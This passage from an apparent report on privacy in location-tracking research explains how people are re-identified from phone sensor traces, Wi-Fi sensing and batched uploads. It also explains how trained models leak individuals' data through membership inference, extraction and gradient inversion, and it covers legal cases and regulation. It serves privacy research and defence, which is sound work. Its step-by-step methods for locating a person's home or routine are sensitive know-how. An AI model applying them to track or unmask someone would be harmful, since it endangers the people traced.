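The true route would probably be the only one left. In a city with a regular grid, most turns are right angles and most blocks are the same length, so each turn would rule out fewer routes. If each turn ruled out only half of them, about 195 would remain after eight turns.

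Real sensors make the task harder. When distance is calculated from acceleration, small errors grow with the square of the time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds up to 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Programs therefore depend more on turns than on distances, and traffic jams change the times between turns. Repetition helps the attacker, since a 90-day study would record about 60 drives to work along much the same streets. Knowing where the driver lives also removes most of the candidate routes.

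Recording in short bursts with long pauses, as the pain study mentioned earlier did, defends well against this because it misses most of the turns in a drive. It does much less to prevent recognition by gait, which may need only ten seconds of walking.

Air pressure sensors add smaller clues. Pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre of height, so going up one storey lowers it by roughly 36 pascals. The weather can change it by hundreds of pascals in a day, but a sudden drop within a minute suggests a lift. Counting the storeys could show which floor someone lives on, which weakens the protection that large apartment blocks gave people in the Swiss test. Pressure changes during a drive could also show which of two similar routes someone took, if only one goes over a hill.

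A microphone may record a station announcement, which could reveal where the phone is. If two phones pick up the same noises at the same moment, they are probably in the same place, so a named person's phone can reveal where an unnamed one was. Loudness values alone reveal much less than the raw sound. Light is the weakest clue, because a pocket blocks it. Even if the phone has a clear view of the sky, the time of sunrise shifts by only a minute for about every 20 kilometres east or west at the latitude of Milan. This might show which region someone is in, but it wouldn't distinguish between volunteers in a single city.

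Wi-Fi signals can be much more precise. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), the unencrypted reports that devices send to routers also allow fine-grained localisation and gesture recognition. If a router in a known building recognises someone, that also reveals where they are.

### People who never joined

Environmental sensors also record people who are not in the study. If a volunteer's phone records sound at home, it may pick up the volunteer's partner. If it lists nearby Bluetooth devices, and the partner's headphones keep the same identifier, the list shows when the partner is at home. The partner has no pseudonymous code and hasn't signed a consent form. A visitor who objects can't easily have their data removed, because the team doesn't know which rows concern them.

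Identifying the volunteer also exposes bystanders. Once an attacker knows that K7Q2 lives at a certain address, it isn't hard to guess whose voice is on the recordings every night. The team can reduce this risk by keeping only the volume of the sound and removing the identifiers of other people's devices before the data leaves the phone.

Wi-Fi sensing makes it even harder for bystanders to protect themselves. A system that monitors an older person's breathing through Wi-Fi may also pick up carers and visitors. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* warns that data collected for such purposes can be enough to identify people. In the Karlsruhe experiment, recognition was only slightly less accurate when the receiving antenna was in the next room. In Critical Comms' *Wi-Fi routers turned into surveillance devices*, Strufe explains that switching off your own device doesn't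 help if other Wi-Fi devices nearby are active.

Todt and colleagues give the example of a state that uses a café's Wi-Fi to record people on their way to a protest. Protesters often leave their phones at home to avoid tracking. But if the state had recorded them at the same café on days when they carried their phones, it could link the new recordings to those earlier visits. This would require a system that still works weeks later and on a busy street. The experiment used controlled walks past fixed antennas and didn't test either condition.

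Bhatia and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such systems ask for informed consent, offer a visible way to opt out, and process the data locally where possible. Consent is realistic in an office where everyone has a contract, but it is harder to get from people walking past a café, who would first need to know that its router does more than provide internet access.

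## What does avoiding real-time collection protect against?

Delaying collection changes only how soon a recipient can use the data. This matters a great deal to a volunteer with a stalker. It matters very little if the records leak next year, because the volunteer's home, habits and gait can still identify them in delayed data.

### How a batched upload works

In the example study, the app writes a position every five minutes to a file on the phone, called a buffer. It sends the file over an encrypted connection when a trigger occurs, such as a set time, a Wi-Fi connection, a charging cable or some combination of these. The app should delete its own copy only after the server confirms that it has everything, because a dropped connection could otherwise lose the whole day's data.

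At 50 bytes per position, a day of data takes up about 14 kilobytes and all 90 days about 1.3 megabytes, so storage space is not a problem. The main reasons to upload every night are that the study then loses only one day of data if a phone is lost, and that the team soon notices if an app has stopped recording.

The timing of an upload can reveal where a volunteer is. If the app uploads as soon as the phone joins the home Wi-Fi, anyone watching the server can tell from a new batch that the volunteer has just come home, and may infer from a missing batch that they are still out. The team can avoid this by adding a random wait of several hours, or by uploading at 3 a.m., when nearly everyone is at home.

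Waiting to upload also leaves more data on the phone for a thief, partner or police officer to find, up to a full day's worth with nightly uploads. If the app uploads only over Wi-Fi and the volunteer travels for two weeks without it, the buffer grows to 4,032 positions. The app can reduce this risk by encrypting each reading with a public key. Only the team has the private key needed to decrypt the readings, so they can't be decrypted on the phone. Encryption may help little if the phone also holds dated photos and a map history.

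### Sending later, recording less often and blurring the time

Delaying an upload is different from recording less often or making the recorded times less exact, though people sometimes confuse it with these measures. Suppose a volunteer visits a clinic from 14:10 to 14:50.

| Measure | What the server receives | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Live upload | Eight positions with exact times | Within seconds |
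| Nightly upload | The same eight positions with the same times | That night |
| Live upload, recording once an hour | One position, or none if the visit falls between two recordings | Within seconds |
| Live upload, times rounded to four hours | Eight positions marked "12:00 to 16:00" | Within seconds |

A nightly batch can hold exactly the same trace as a live feed, with the same unicity, because unicity depends on when the phone recorded the positions, not when they arrived. Rounding the times makes a stored file harder to search, but it gives no protection against someone watching a live feed, who can see when each row arrives.

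Some methods delay data and also make it less precise. In 2003, Marco Gruteser and Dirk Grunwald proposed that a trusted server hold back a request until a set number of people had visited the same area, which could take hours on a quiet street. The server then passes on the place with a time interval instead of the exact time, so the recipient can't tell which of the visitors sent the request. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of such methods, mentions a scheme that sometimes fails to deliver a request, and is more likely to protect a request if it is allowed to delay it. The protection comes from hiding the exact time, not from the delay itself, so a nightly upload with exact times doesn't provide it.

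Pyrgelis and colleagues found that blurring both time and place always protected people better than blurring only one. They tested time slots from five minutes to an hour and areas from 0.2 to 125 kilometres. Blurring place looked more effective than blurring time, but this may be because they tested a much wider range of areas.

### Which threats a delay stops

A delay protects people best against someone who wants to follow, intercept or ambush them now. To work, it must last longer than the person stays in one place. A minute after sending its position, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is about 800 metres away, but a patient who has just sat down in a waiting room may be there for an hour. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) reports that 454 students in Denmark made about 2.9 stops a day of more than 15 minutes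 each, so a typical stop, including nights at home, must have lasted several hours. Hourly uploads, like those in the South African study, would often still show where someone is, but nightly uploads usually wouldn't, except when the person is ill at home or in hospital.

A delay does not make it harder to find a volunteer's home. The first full night adds 96 positions there, and they are just as useful to an attacker the next morning. A delay does not make habits harder to find either, since they only become visible after days or weeks.

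A delay also barely reduces the data exposed in a later breach. If a thief copied the server's files at the end of day 60, they would get 17,280 positions per person from a live study. They would get at least 16,992 from a study with nightly uploads, because only the last day's positions could still be on the phone.

Legal demands also reach stored data. *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* (Albert and Kortz, 2021), written for a court case about rental scooters, gives several examples, none of which depended on live data. In Illinois, a stalker under a restraining order subpoenaed an ex-spouse's motorway toll records and used them to track the family's movements. In Austin, police saw on camera footage which brand of scooter a bank robber had escaped on, then subpoenaed the rider's account details from the company. In Chicago, injury lawyers subpoenaed the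 city's scooter database to solve a hit-and-run.

### Guessing where someone is from old data

A stalker who can't see where someone is today can guess from where they were on earlier days. Song et al. (2010) measured how predictable people's movements are, using three months of phone records from 45,000 people. They divided time into hours and used the nearest phone tower as the location, which placed a person within about three square kilometres.

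They expressed the uncertainty about a person's location in bits. If people moved at random among the places they visit, the typical uncertainty would be six bits, which corresponds to 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. But people favour certain places and visit them in a regular order. Taking this into account left only 0.8 bits, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 places. A formula called Fano's inequality converts this uncertainty, S, into the highest accuracy that any prediction method could reach, Π:

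S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of places. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the second term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the formula gives 0.37 + 0.42 ≈ 0.8 bits. So even a perfect method would be right at most about 93% of the time.

This figure is an upper limit, and Song et al. did not build a model that reached it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, point out that nobody can observe the true limit directly, and that different methods of estimating it make different assumptions. A more practical result is that guessing a person's most visited tower for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time on average and about 90% at night, with the lowest values around lunchtime and in the early evening. These percentages probably slightly overstate the method's accuracy.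 The records typically showed a person's location in only about 30% of hours, so each hour of the week had about four observations, and Song et al. scored the guess on the same weeks they had used to choose it.

*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that such high limits largely reflect people staying where they are. Cuttone and colleagues tested this with cells 50 metres wide and steps of 15 minutes. A model that knew a student's current cell predicted the next one correctly about 70% of the time, but guessing that the student hadn't moved worked almost as well. With a nightly upload, an attacker can't make this guess because they don't know where the person was 15 minutes ago. Always guessing the student's most frequent cell was right only about 40% of the time.

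A better model can recover some of that loss by using the hour and the day of the week. The model in *Where to Go Next Day* (2025) predicts where a person will be throughout the next day from the days before, as an attacker who has just received a nightly batch would have to. In tests on 2010 phone data from 50,000 people in Boston, it placed them in the right one-kilometre square for 58% of half-hour slots.

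Even much older data can help predict where someone will be. In *Far Out*, Sadilek and Krumm (2012) trained a model on the first half of each person's GPS record and tested it on the second half, sometimes months or years ahead. For people who carried GPS loggers, the model was right 84% of the time. However, it grouped everything outside a person's ten most visited areas as "other", so a correct prediction didn't always identify where the person was. Predicting weeks ahead has since become a standard test. *Classical Feature Embeddings Help in BERT-Based Human Mobility Prediction* (2025) describes the HuMob Challenge 2023, in which teams had to predict the movements of 20,000 people over 15 days, a much longer period than a one-night delay.

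### One volunteer's Thursday

Suppose a stalker has access to the example study's server on a Thursday in the ninth week, and the latest data is from the previous night. At 11:00 the volunteer K7Q2 is at work, as on the last eight Thursdays, so the stalker can predict this and wait outside without live data. At 14:10 K7Q2 goes to a clinic for the first time. Nothing in the earlier data suggests a clinic visit, so the stalker doesn't know to go there.

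Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) measured this difference between routine and unusual trips in Shenzhen in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*. They tried to predict where each of 1,000 residents would make their first new stop after 14:00 on a Monday, choosing from 100 places and using data from the previous six days and that morning. In 55% of cases, the person returned to a place they had already visited that week. Ranking places by the person's own past visits found the right one in 55% of these return trips, but could not find first-time destinations. A language model found the right place in 33% of the return trips. It found 0.4% of the first-time destinations, which is worse than guessing at random. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve the predictions.

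The exact percentages depend on how the researchers built the lists. Most of the 99 wrong answers were close to the person's current position, so the true destination was the farthest option in 62% of lists. When the wrong answers were instead popular places across the city, the language model's overall accuracy on the same 300 people rose from 22% to 64%. A model trained on the original lists also found 14% of first-time destinations, although it did far better overall when the true destination was the farthest option. A real attacker has no list of 100 places that is sure to contain the true destination.

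With 90 days of data instead of a week, fewer places would be new. Cuttone and colleagues had at least three months of data per student and still found that 20 to 25% of moves were to new places. At 2.9 stops a day, K7Q2 would make about 260 stops during the study, including 52 to 65 at new places. Their simple model predicted the next place, whether new or familiar, correctly only about 40% of the time, and the estimated maximum was 68%. *Secrets Everywhere* gives much higher accuracies for recent models, perhaps partly because researchers used larger areas or shorter time steps, which make prediction easier.

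The delay protects the clinic visit only until the next upload. That night the server receives all eight positions with their exact times, and anyone who later obtains the file can see them. The stalker has missed the chance to confront K7Q2 at the clinic, but an employer could still learn about the visit, which is probably the greater worry for most patients. And if K7Q2 has an appointment every Thursday, the stalker can soon predict that part of the routine too.

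### Can an attacker combine the batches?

In the example study, a thief needs no skill to combine the batches. Every batch carries the same code, so the thief can put the 90 files end to end. The team can make this harder by blurring the positions before each upload.

Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Learning to Attack*, tested whether a series of blurred positions reveals more than each one alone. They replaced every true position with a region of at least ten grid cells, each about 100 to 150 metres wide. Their attack trains on the blurred regions of many trips, without seeing the true positions, to learn which movements between cells are likely, such as continuing along a road. It then looks for the path that best fits the whole series, using both earlier and later regions.

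Compared with picking a random cell from each region, the attack reduced the average error by 22 to 31% across four datasets. In Beijing, for example, it fell from 265 to 204 metres. That is a real loss of privacy, but an error of 200 metres in a city still leaves many possible buildings. The largest error on each trip fell clearly in Beijing but barely changed in the other three datasets. The positions were only 3 to 18 seconds apart and came from single trips, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on batches sent a day apart.

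Places that people return to are easier to recover, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the app hides K7Q2's home each night in a square 500 metres wide, placed at random around it. The home must lie in every one of these squares, so the attacker can discard everything outside their overlap. After n nights, the average width of the overlap is:

2 × 500 ÷ (n + 1) metres

After nine nights it is 100 metres, and after 90 nights it is 11 metres, about the width of a house. A fixed grid avoids this problem because the home falls in the same square every night.

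### The Los Angeles scooter case

Companies began renting out electric scooters in Los Angeles in 2017. Riders could leave them anywhere, and the scooters soon cluttered the pavements. The city introduced a permit scheme in 2018. To get a permit, companies had to report in real time when and where each ride started and ended, and report its route within 24 hours. The reports did not contain riders' names.

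The city wanted live data so its transport department could actively manage the streets and communicate directly with the companies. It also wanted to check whether scooters were properly parked and whether companies served all parts of the city fairly.

Justin Sanchez, who used the scooters to get to work and visit friends, sued in 2020 with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argued that the city could easily combine the data with other information to identify riders and retrace their past trips, such as visits to a therapist's office. He said this made the collection an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

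Albert and Kortz supported him on behalf of seven experts. They argued that anyone who noted the time, place and direction of a single ride could find it in the data. An abuser who had access to the data and knew a victim's usual movements could work out the victim's location in near real time. They also doubted that the city needed such detail. GPS in a city is typically accurate only to about 40 feet, too imprecise to show whether a scooter is blocking the pavement. Most cities left the data with the companies and sent them queries, while Los Angeles alone required companies to supply every trip live.

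A federal court dismissed the case in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2022. The appeals court's opinion, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (Hurwitz, 2022), relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people can't expect privacy for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Sanchez knew that the companies had to track the scooters to charge for rides. The data also covered separate trips on scooters that constantly changed riders, and it could not be linked to a person without other information. The court held that even if the city could later work out who had taken a ride, "an inference is not a search".

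The courts dismissed the case before either side could gather evidence, so nobody tested how easily the city could identify riders or whether it needed live data. The lower court also found that any search would be reasonable, but the appeals court didn't consider that question.

The difference between live trip ends and delayed routes played almost no part in the decision. The Supreme Court had earlier found stored phone records more worrying than live GPS tracking of a car, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Hurwitz recounts that the justices worried police could go back through years of movements without having chosen a suspect in advance. They gave no opinion on live phone tracking. The scooter ruling came before *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's case about police demands for Google's location data.

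### Real-time identification in the EU AI Act

European law gives timing more weight, at least for biometric identification, which recognises people by features such as their face or gait. The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. The ban doesn't cover ordinary GPS traces, but it could apply to a camera system that recognises people by their gait.

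Under the EU AI Act, identification is real-time if the system captures the data, compares it and identifies the person without a significant delay. The definition also includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", so police can't escape the ban by holding back footage for five minutes. The Act doesn't set a number of minutes. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place, and the same test determines whether a delay protects a volunteer from an ambush.

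The rules for later identification are looser. Police may search stored footage for a suspect if a court or an administrative authority approves, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to identify a suspect for the first time based on objective facts about the crime. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person.

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft law, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the distinction, arguing that later identification is not always less intrusive. If police can identify everyone who attended a political protest, people may stay away whether the identification takes seconds or days. Lawmakers later added the approval rule, which addresses part of this criticism. But the delay does not reduce the harm to a protester who loses a job after police identify them from last week's footage.

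### Services that need live data

Some services need location data in real time. A navigation app must know where the driver is to announce the next turn, a taxi must find its passenger, and an ambulance must find the caller. Cars that warn each other of a collision need positions less than a second old. *Preserving Co-Location Privacy in Geo-Social Networks* (2012) bases the choice of safeguard on what a service needs. A service that needs an exact place but can publish later can blur the time, but if it needs both the exact place and the exact time, it can't blur either.

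These services can still limit how much they collect. A taxi company needs a passenger's live position only for a few minutes before pickup. A traffic service needs to know how fast cars are moving on a road now, but not which cars were there yesterday.

Research studies rarely need live positions. A team that wants to send a questionnaire when a volunteer arrives somewhere can let the phone detect the arrival by itself. The team can also check that the app is working by having the phone report how many readings it has stored, without sending the readings themselves. The example study needs no live data, because the team trains its model after the 90 days end. The Breda app sends positions every 60 seconds, although the university's research on tourist areas doesn't seem to require data that recent.

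## Does a model trained on movement data still reveal the people in it?

After training its model, the example study's team could delete every trace and keep only the model, so a thief would have no file of positions to search. But the model learned from individual people's traces and may still contain some information about K7Q2.

### What happens to a trace in training

During training, a computer gives the model part of a trace and compares the next place it predicts with the real one. The computer then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right answer more likely. After many rounds, the parameters reflect both general habits, such as leaving for work at about eight, and particular ones, such as K7Q2's walk from a specific office to a specific gym.

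Some models don't use the pseudonymous codes. Others turn each code into a user vector, a list of numbers learned for that person, so that the model can make different predictions for two people in the same place. The vector is a compact description of the person's habits, and anyone who can enter the code into the model can get predictions based on it.

Memorisation means that a model retains details of particular people's data beyond the general pattern it needed to learn. An attacker can exploit this to work out whether someone's data was in the training set (membership inference) or to recover the data itself, such as places the person visited (extraction). Membership alone reveals an illness if everyone in the training set was a patient at the same clinic.

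### Asking a model where someone goes

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, tried both attacks on models that recommend the next place to visit. They used check-ins that people in New York had posted on two apps, with 1,070 users and 4,556 places in the Foursquare data and 1,419 users and 2,559 places in the Gowalla data. The attacker couldn't see the check-ins or the model's parameters, but could enter a user's code with a place and a time and read the model's score for every possible next place.

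In the simplest attack, the attacker enters the target's code with 50 random starting places, all at midday, and averages the scores. A place that scores highly whatever the starting place is probably one the person visits often. Against the most accurate model, trained on the Foursquare data, the attack found the most visited place for about 30% of users. A random guess among 4,556 places would be right 0.02% of the time, though an attacker without the model would do better by guessing somewhere popular. More telling evidence comes from a small trial with ten users, whose most visited places made up 18.7% of their data but were the answer to 32.5% of random queries, so the model had exaggerated their habits.

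In another attack, the attacker knew one place the target had visited and tried to recover a sequence of four. This was harder but still worked far better than chance, especially on people who went to few different places.

For membership inference, Cai and colleagues trained 64 models with the target's data and 64 without it, using a similar dataset that the attacker is assumed to have. They then compared how well the real model's score fits each group:

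Λ = p(score | target included) ÷ p(score | target left out)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target was in the training data. The attack did clearly better than guessing, both for single places and for whole trips. Places with few other visitors were the most exposed, as were the trips of users with few check-ins.

All these attacks need the target's code. An attacker who can't link K7Q2 to a name learns only an unnamed person's favourite place, but if that place is a home or an office, the attacker can start looking for a name there. Cai and colleagues also point out that an insider could run the attacks after the company has deleted the training data. A promise to delete traces is therefore incomplete unless it covers the model.

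### Who is memorised most

*Secrets Everywhere* examines memorisation in continuous traces instead of check-ins. The researchers trained several models on 2,000 three-day traces from each of three datasets: YJMob100K, Shenzhen and Shanghai. They compared each training trace with traces not used in training, from people who moved in a similar pattern but in other places. A model that had learned only the pattern would score them all about equally, so about 10% of the training traces would rank in the top tenth of their comparison group. With a simple neural network, the share was 89% for YJMob100K, 67% for Shenzhen and 22% for Shanghai.

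Part of this may come from the model not knowing some places, rather than from it memorising people. YJMob100K has about 31,000 cells, and many of them probably appear rarely or never in the 2,000 training traces. The model would then give low scores to anyone who visited those cells.

In Shenzhen, the model memorised people with fixed routines most, and people who often explored new places much less. This is compatible with the finding by Cai and colleagues that rarely visited places are the most exposed to membership inference, though the two seem to conflict. A routine repeats the same example many times in the training data, and when a place has only one visitor, the model can learn about it only from that person's data.

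Poor and carefully trained models both posed a privacy risk. The network memorised training data without showing signs of overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data at the expense of new data. The least accurate model in Shenzhen, which predicted the next place correctly only 32% of the time, memorised the most.

*Secrets Everywhere* also tests extraction. A program tried to reconstruct the rest of a three-day trace from its first 6, 12 or 24 hours. In another test, it tried to find a person's workplace from their home. In the Shanghai data, strongly memorised traces took fewer guesses to extract, but the link was weaker in some of the other data. These tests measured how many guesses an attack needed, so their results can't be compared directly with the 30% from New York.

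A language model given someone's location history in its prompt, like the one that predicted where Shenzhen residents would go after 14:00, doesn't memorise that history, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. But whoever runs the model receives the history, and if they store it and use it in later training, the trained model could memorise it.

### Are synthetic traces safe to publish?

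Instead of real traces, a team could publish synthetic ones made by a generator, a model trained to imitate the originals. Many developers assume that this protects privacy because no synthetic trace belongs to a real person. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, using four generators and full access to their parameters. They measured how often an attack gave a trace from the training data a higher score than one that had been left out. Guessing would give 50%. The attack reached 70% on a generator called MoveSim and about 50% on the other three. They tried only one attack on each generator, so a result near 50% is weak evidence of safety.

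One of the three was LSTM-TrajGAN, which Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) attacked with 98.5% accuracy in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*. The two results differ because LSTM-TrajGAN generates traces by altering real ones. Bouras and colleagues tested whether a trace had been in the training data, while Cherigui and colleagues tested whether it was among those altered for publication. Someone whose trace will be altered and published needs protection from the second attack too.

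The attack finds the published trace closest to the target's real one and, if the match is close enough, infers that the target was in the training data. It worked just as well when the attacker had only the published data for setting the threshold. With only a quarter of the target's visits, it was right about 82 to 84% of the time. The attacker must already know part of the target's trace and learns only that the target's data was used in training.

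Cherigui and colleagues linked 76% of the traces altered by LSTM-TrajGAN to the right user. The model's developers had reason to think it was private, because a program that linked 94% of real traces to the right user linked only 46% of the altered ones. But they had trained that program on real traces, while Cherigui and colleagues trained it on altered ones, as an attacker could.

Other developers' privacy tests can also make a generator look safer than it is. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports training a program to tell training traces from synthetic ones. The program was right only 50 to 60% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence of strong privacy. Yet a generator that copied its training traces exactly would pass this test, because the copies would be indistinguishable from the originals. A proper test compares people in the training data with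 people left out of it. *M-STAR* (2025) reports a check for exact copies that found none, but a near copy could still reveal where someone lives. *diffGHOST* (2026) instead builds limits on memorisation into the generator.

### What wearable companies tell their users

Companies have trained much larger models on data from watches and fitness bands. Narayanswamy and colleagues at Google trained a health model on more than two billion hours of readings, with 34 measurements for every minute, including movement, altitude, heart rate and sleep. They report that the data was de-identified and not linked to any other information. The wearers had agreed to its use for research and for developing health and wellness products. An ethics board exempted the project from full review because it reused existing data.

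Google used similar consent for *SensorLM* (2025) and *LSM-2* (2025), two earlier models. The consent text gave detecting flu outbreaks as an example of what the data had made possible. The researchers tested the models on health conditions using a separate study with its own ethics approval and consent form. Stanford University offered a clearer choice to the people whose recordings are in *OpenMHC*. They could decide whether their data would be shared with researchers worldwide, and the release includes only those who agreed.

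These assurances concern permission and names. Data described as "de-identified" may still carry a code that connects all of a wearer's days, and even without a code, activity totals can sometimes identify people, as Na and colleagues showed with much coarser data. Consent to product development leaves open what happens to a trained model when someone withdraws. A board can exempt a project without anyone testing whether an outsider could recover readings from the model.

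The risk may still be small. With five million people in the training data, each one probably has little influence on the model, and knowing that someone was in the data would reveal little more than that they own a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. But only a test on the finished model could show whether it has memorised some wearers' unusual readings.

### Keeping the trace on the phone

With federated learning, the example study could train its model without collecting traces. The server sends the current model to every phone. Each phone trains it on its own trace and returns an update, a list of changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

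An update can still reveal where the phone has been. Many models store a row of numbers for each place, and training may change only the rows for places in the phone's trace. Anyone who can see the update can then list those places, but can't tell when the person was there.

A gradient inversion attack tries to recover more. The server invents some data, calculates the update it would cause, and keeps changing the data until this matches the real update:

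x* = the x′ that minimises ‖g(x′) − g‖

Here g is the update from the phone and g(x′) is the one from the invented data.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, adapted this attack to movement data. Their version starts each round from the location it recovered in the last one, since people rarely move far in a short time, and shifts its guesses onto the road network. In one test, its error was 62% smaller than the best attack designed for other kinds of data. A second version, in which a language model helps suggest plausible locations, reduced the error by 68%. The model's updates revealed less as it neared its final form.

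How much a real server could recover is less certain. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Attacks have improved since. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes some that work on updates from large batches of data and others that combine what leaks over many rounds. A study that trained every night for 90 days would give an attacker many rounds to combine.

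Federated learning resembles a batched upload, since the phone sends something occasionally instead of reporting each position live. But after 90 nightly uploads, the server has all 25,920 of K7Q2's positions, while with federated learning it has none. The protection comes from how hard it is to turn an update back into a trace, not from sending less data. An update for a model with a million parameters takes up about four megabytes, nearly 300 times as much as a day of positions.

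Federated learning keeps location traces on the phone, where a thief or a partner could find them. It may need weeks of positions, whereas an app that uploads in batches can delete each day's positions after sending them. The finished model can also memorise data about individuals, as other models can, so the attacks on recommendation models may still work.

### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

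The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous models. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when a model counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because its parameters may have "absorbed" that data. Authorities have to decide case by case.

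A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. As with a dataset, authorities consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The chance must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model isn't anonymous if a few people with unusual or very regular movements remain exposed, even if the average risk is low.

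Training on pseudonymous data counts in a company's favour, as does using methods such as differential privacy, which limits one person's influence on the model. Neither settles whether the model reveals people in the data. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. Passing a test shows only that a model resists the attacks tested. For example, LSTM-TrajGAN, which generates synthetic traces, withstood one membership attack and failed another. If a company can't document that its measures work, the authority can find that the company has failed to meet its obligations.

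The EDPB does not consider any model anonymous if it is designed to supply personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. This could apply to the example study's model if it keeps a user vector for each volunteer, because someone who enters the code K7Q2 is asking for that volunteer's habits. The team could remove the vectors before sharing the model, but would still have to test what the other parameters reveal.

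## What stronger protections exist, and what do they cost?

Nobody can steal or subpoena a position that no phone recorded, and no model can memorise it. Replacing names with codes and uploading data nightly instead of in real time still leaves every recorded position on the server. Stronger protections remove some of the data, keep it off the server, or change it before anyone else sees it, but each makes the data less useful for some purpose.

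### Recording less and rounding the rest

If the example study recorded a position every half hour instead of every five minutes, each volunteer's trace would shrink from 25,920 positions to 4,320. The app would miss about a third of 20-minute visits to a pharmacy, along with many short trips that the model is supposed to learn. The volunteer's home would still be easy to find from 16 positions a night. A pause button would let volunteers leave out the visits they most want to hide, though a gap every Thursday at two o'clock may itself be a clue.

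Coarsening replaces exact positions with areas and exact times with longer slots. This makes it much harder for a stranger to identify the person behind a trace. The AI agents in the Swiss test needed a street address, but a city cell 500 metres wide can contain hundreds of homes. A rural cell may contain only one, so the team should merge rural cells until each contains, say, 200 homes. The phone also has to round the positions before uploading them, because otherwise a thief or a court could still get the exact ones from the server.

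Rounding locations does little to stop a colleague or an ex-partner, who can recognise someone's record without an exact address. Two random points from a person's record are enough to single out almost everyone in the YJMob100K dataset, even though its positions are already rounded to 500-metre cells. How much rounding reduces the data's usefulness depends on what the team wants to predict. A model trained on 500-metre cells can predict that someone will go to the city centre next, but not which of two cafés on the same street they will choose.

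### Deleting early

Deletion protects people from later thefts and legal demands, while pseudonymous identifiers and delayed collection offer little protection from either. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues that police can't obtain location data that Google no longer has. In December 2023, Google announced in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* that it would shorten the default storage period for new users of its location diary from 18 months to three. The diary held about 720 positions a day on average, so the most it would store per person by default fell from about 390,000 positions to about 66,000.

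Three months of data is still far more than an attacker needs to identify a volunteer. In the example study, one week includes 672 overnight positions, enough to find almost any home. Early deletion reduces how much an attacker can learn about a volunteer's life, but it doesn't make the volunteer much harder to identify.

The study can't delete its data every week, because it trains the model after the 90 days end. It could delete the traces once the model is finished, but then nobody could check the results or train a better model on the same data. Deletion also has to cover backups, contractors' copies and the model itself, if it has memorised any traces.

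### How Google moved location histories onto phones

When location traces stay on people's phones, no server holds all of them, so an insider has nothing to browse and a thief has to break into phones one at a time. Google has stored traces this way on a very large scale.

Location History, which Google now calls Timeline, is an optional record of where a phone has been. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), more than 500 million people had turned it on. It logged a position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and Google kept everyone's data in one repository. Police could therefore use geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

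*Chatrie* began with a robbery at a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they used a warrant to request data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. They eventually obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Such warrants can also expose many people who have nothing to do with a crime. In a brief for the case, Google (2026) describes successfully challenging a warrant that covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at an Islamic centre in New Mexico.

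By July 2025, Google had deleted all Location History data from its servers or moved it to users' phones. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Users can still keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google can't read it.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain such data, even if it covers only a short period. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. Police with a valid warrant can therefore still get location data from any company that has it. The Record reports that other technology companies haven't changed their practices. Google may also still collect locations through searches and other apps, according to EPIC's *Bloomberg Law* (2023). Anyone who can unlock a phone may be able to read the diary on it.

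The move had drawbacks for users. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google would withdraw the web version of Timeline, and Google warned that people who missed a deadline to update their settings could lose some or all of their history. Police also lost a way to find suspects, although the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often it worked.

Researchers can copy this approach if they don't need to see the traces. Each phone could calculate a few results, such as the number of trips per day, and send only those. The phones could also train a model through federated learning, although the updates they send can still leak locations.

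### Recovering traces from totals

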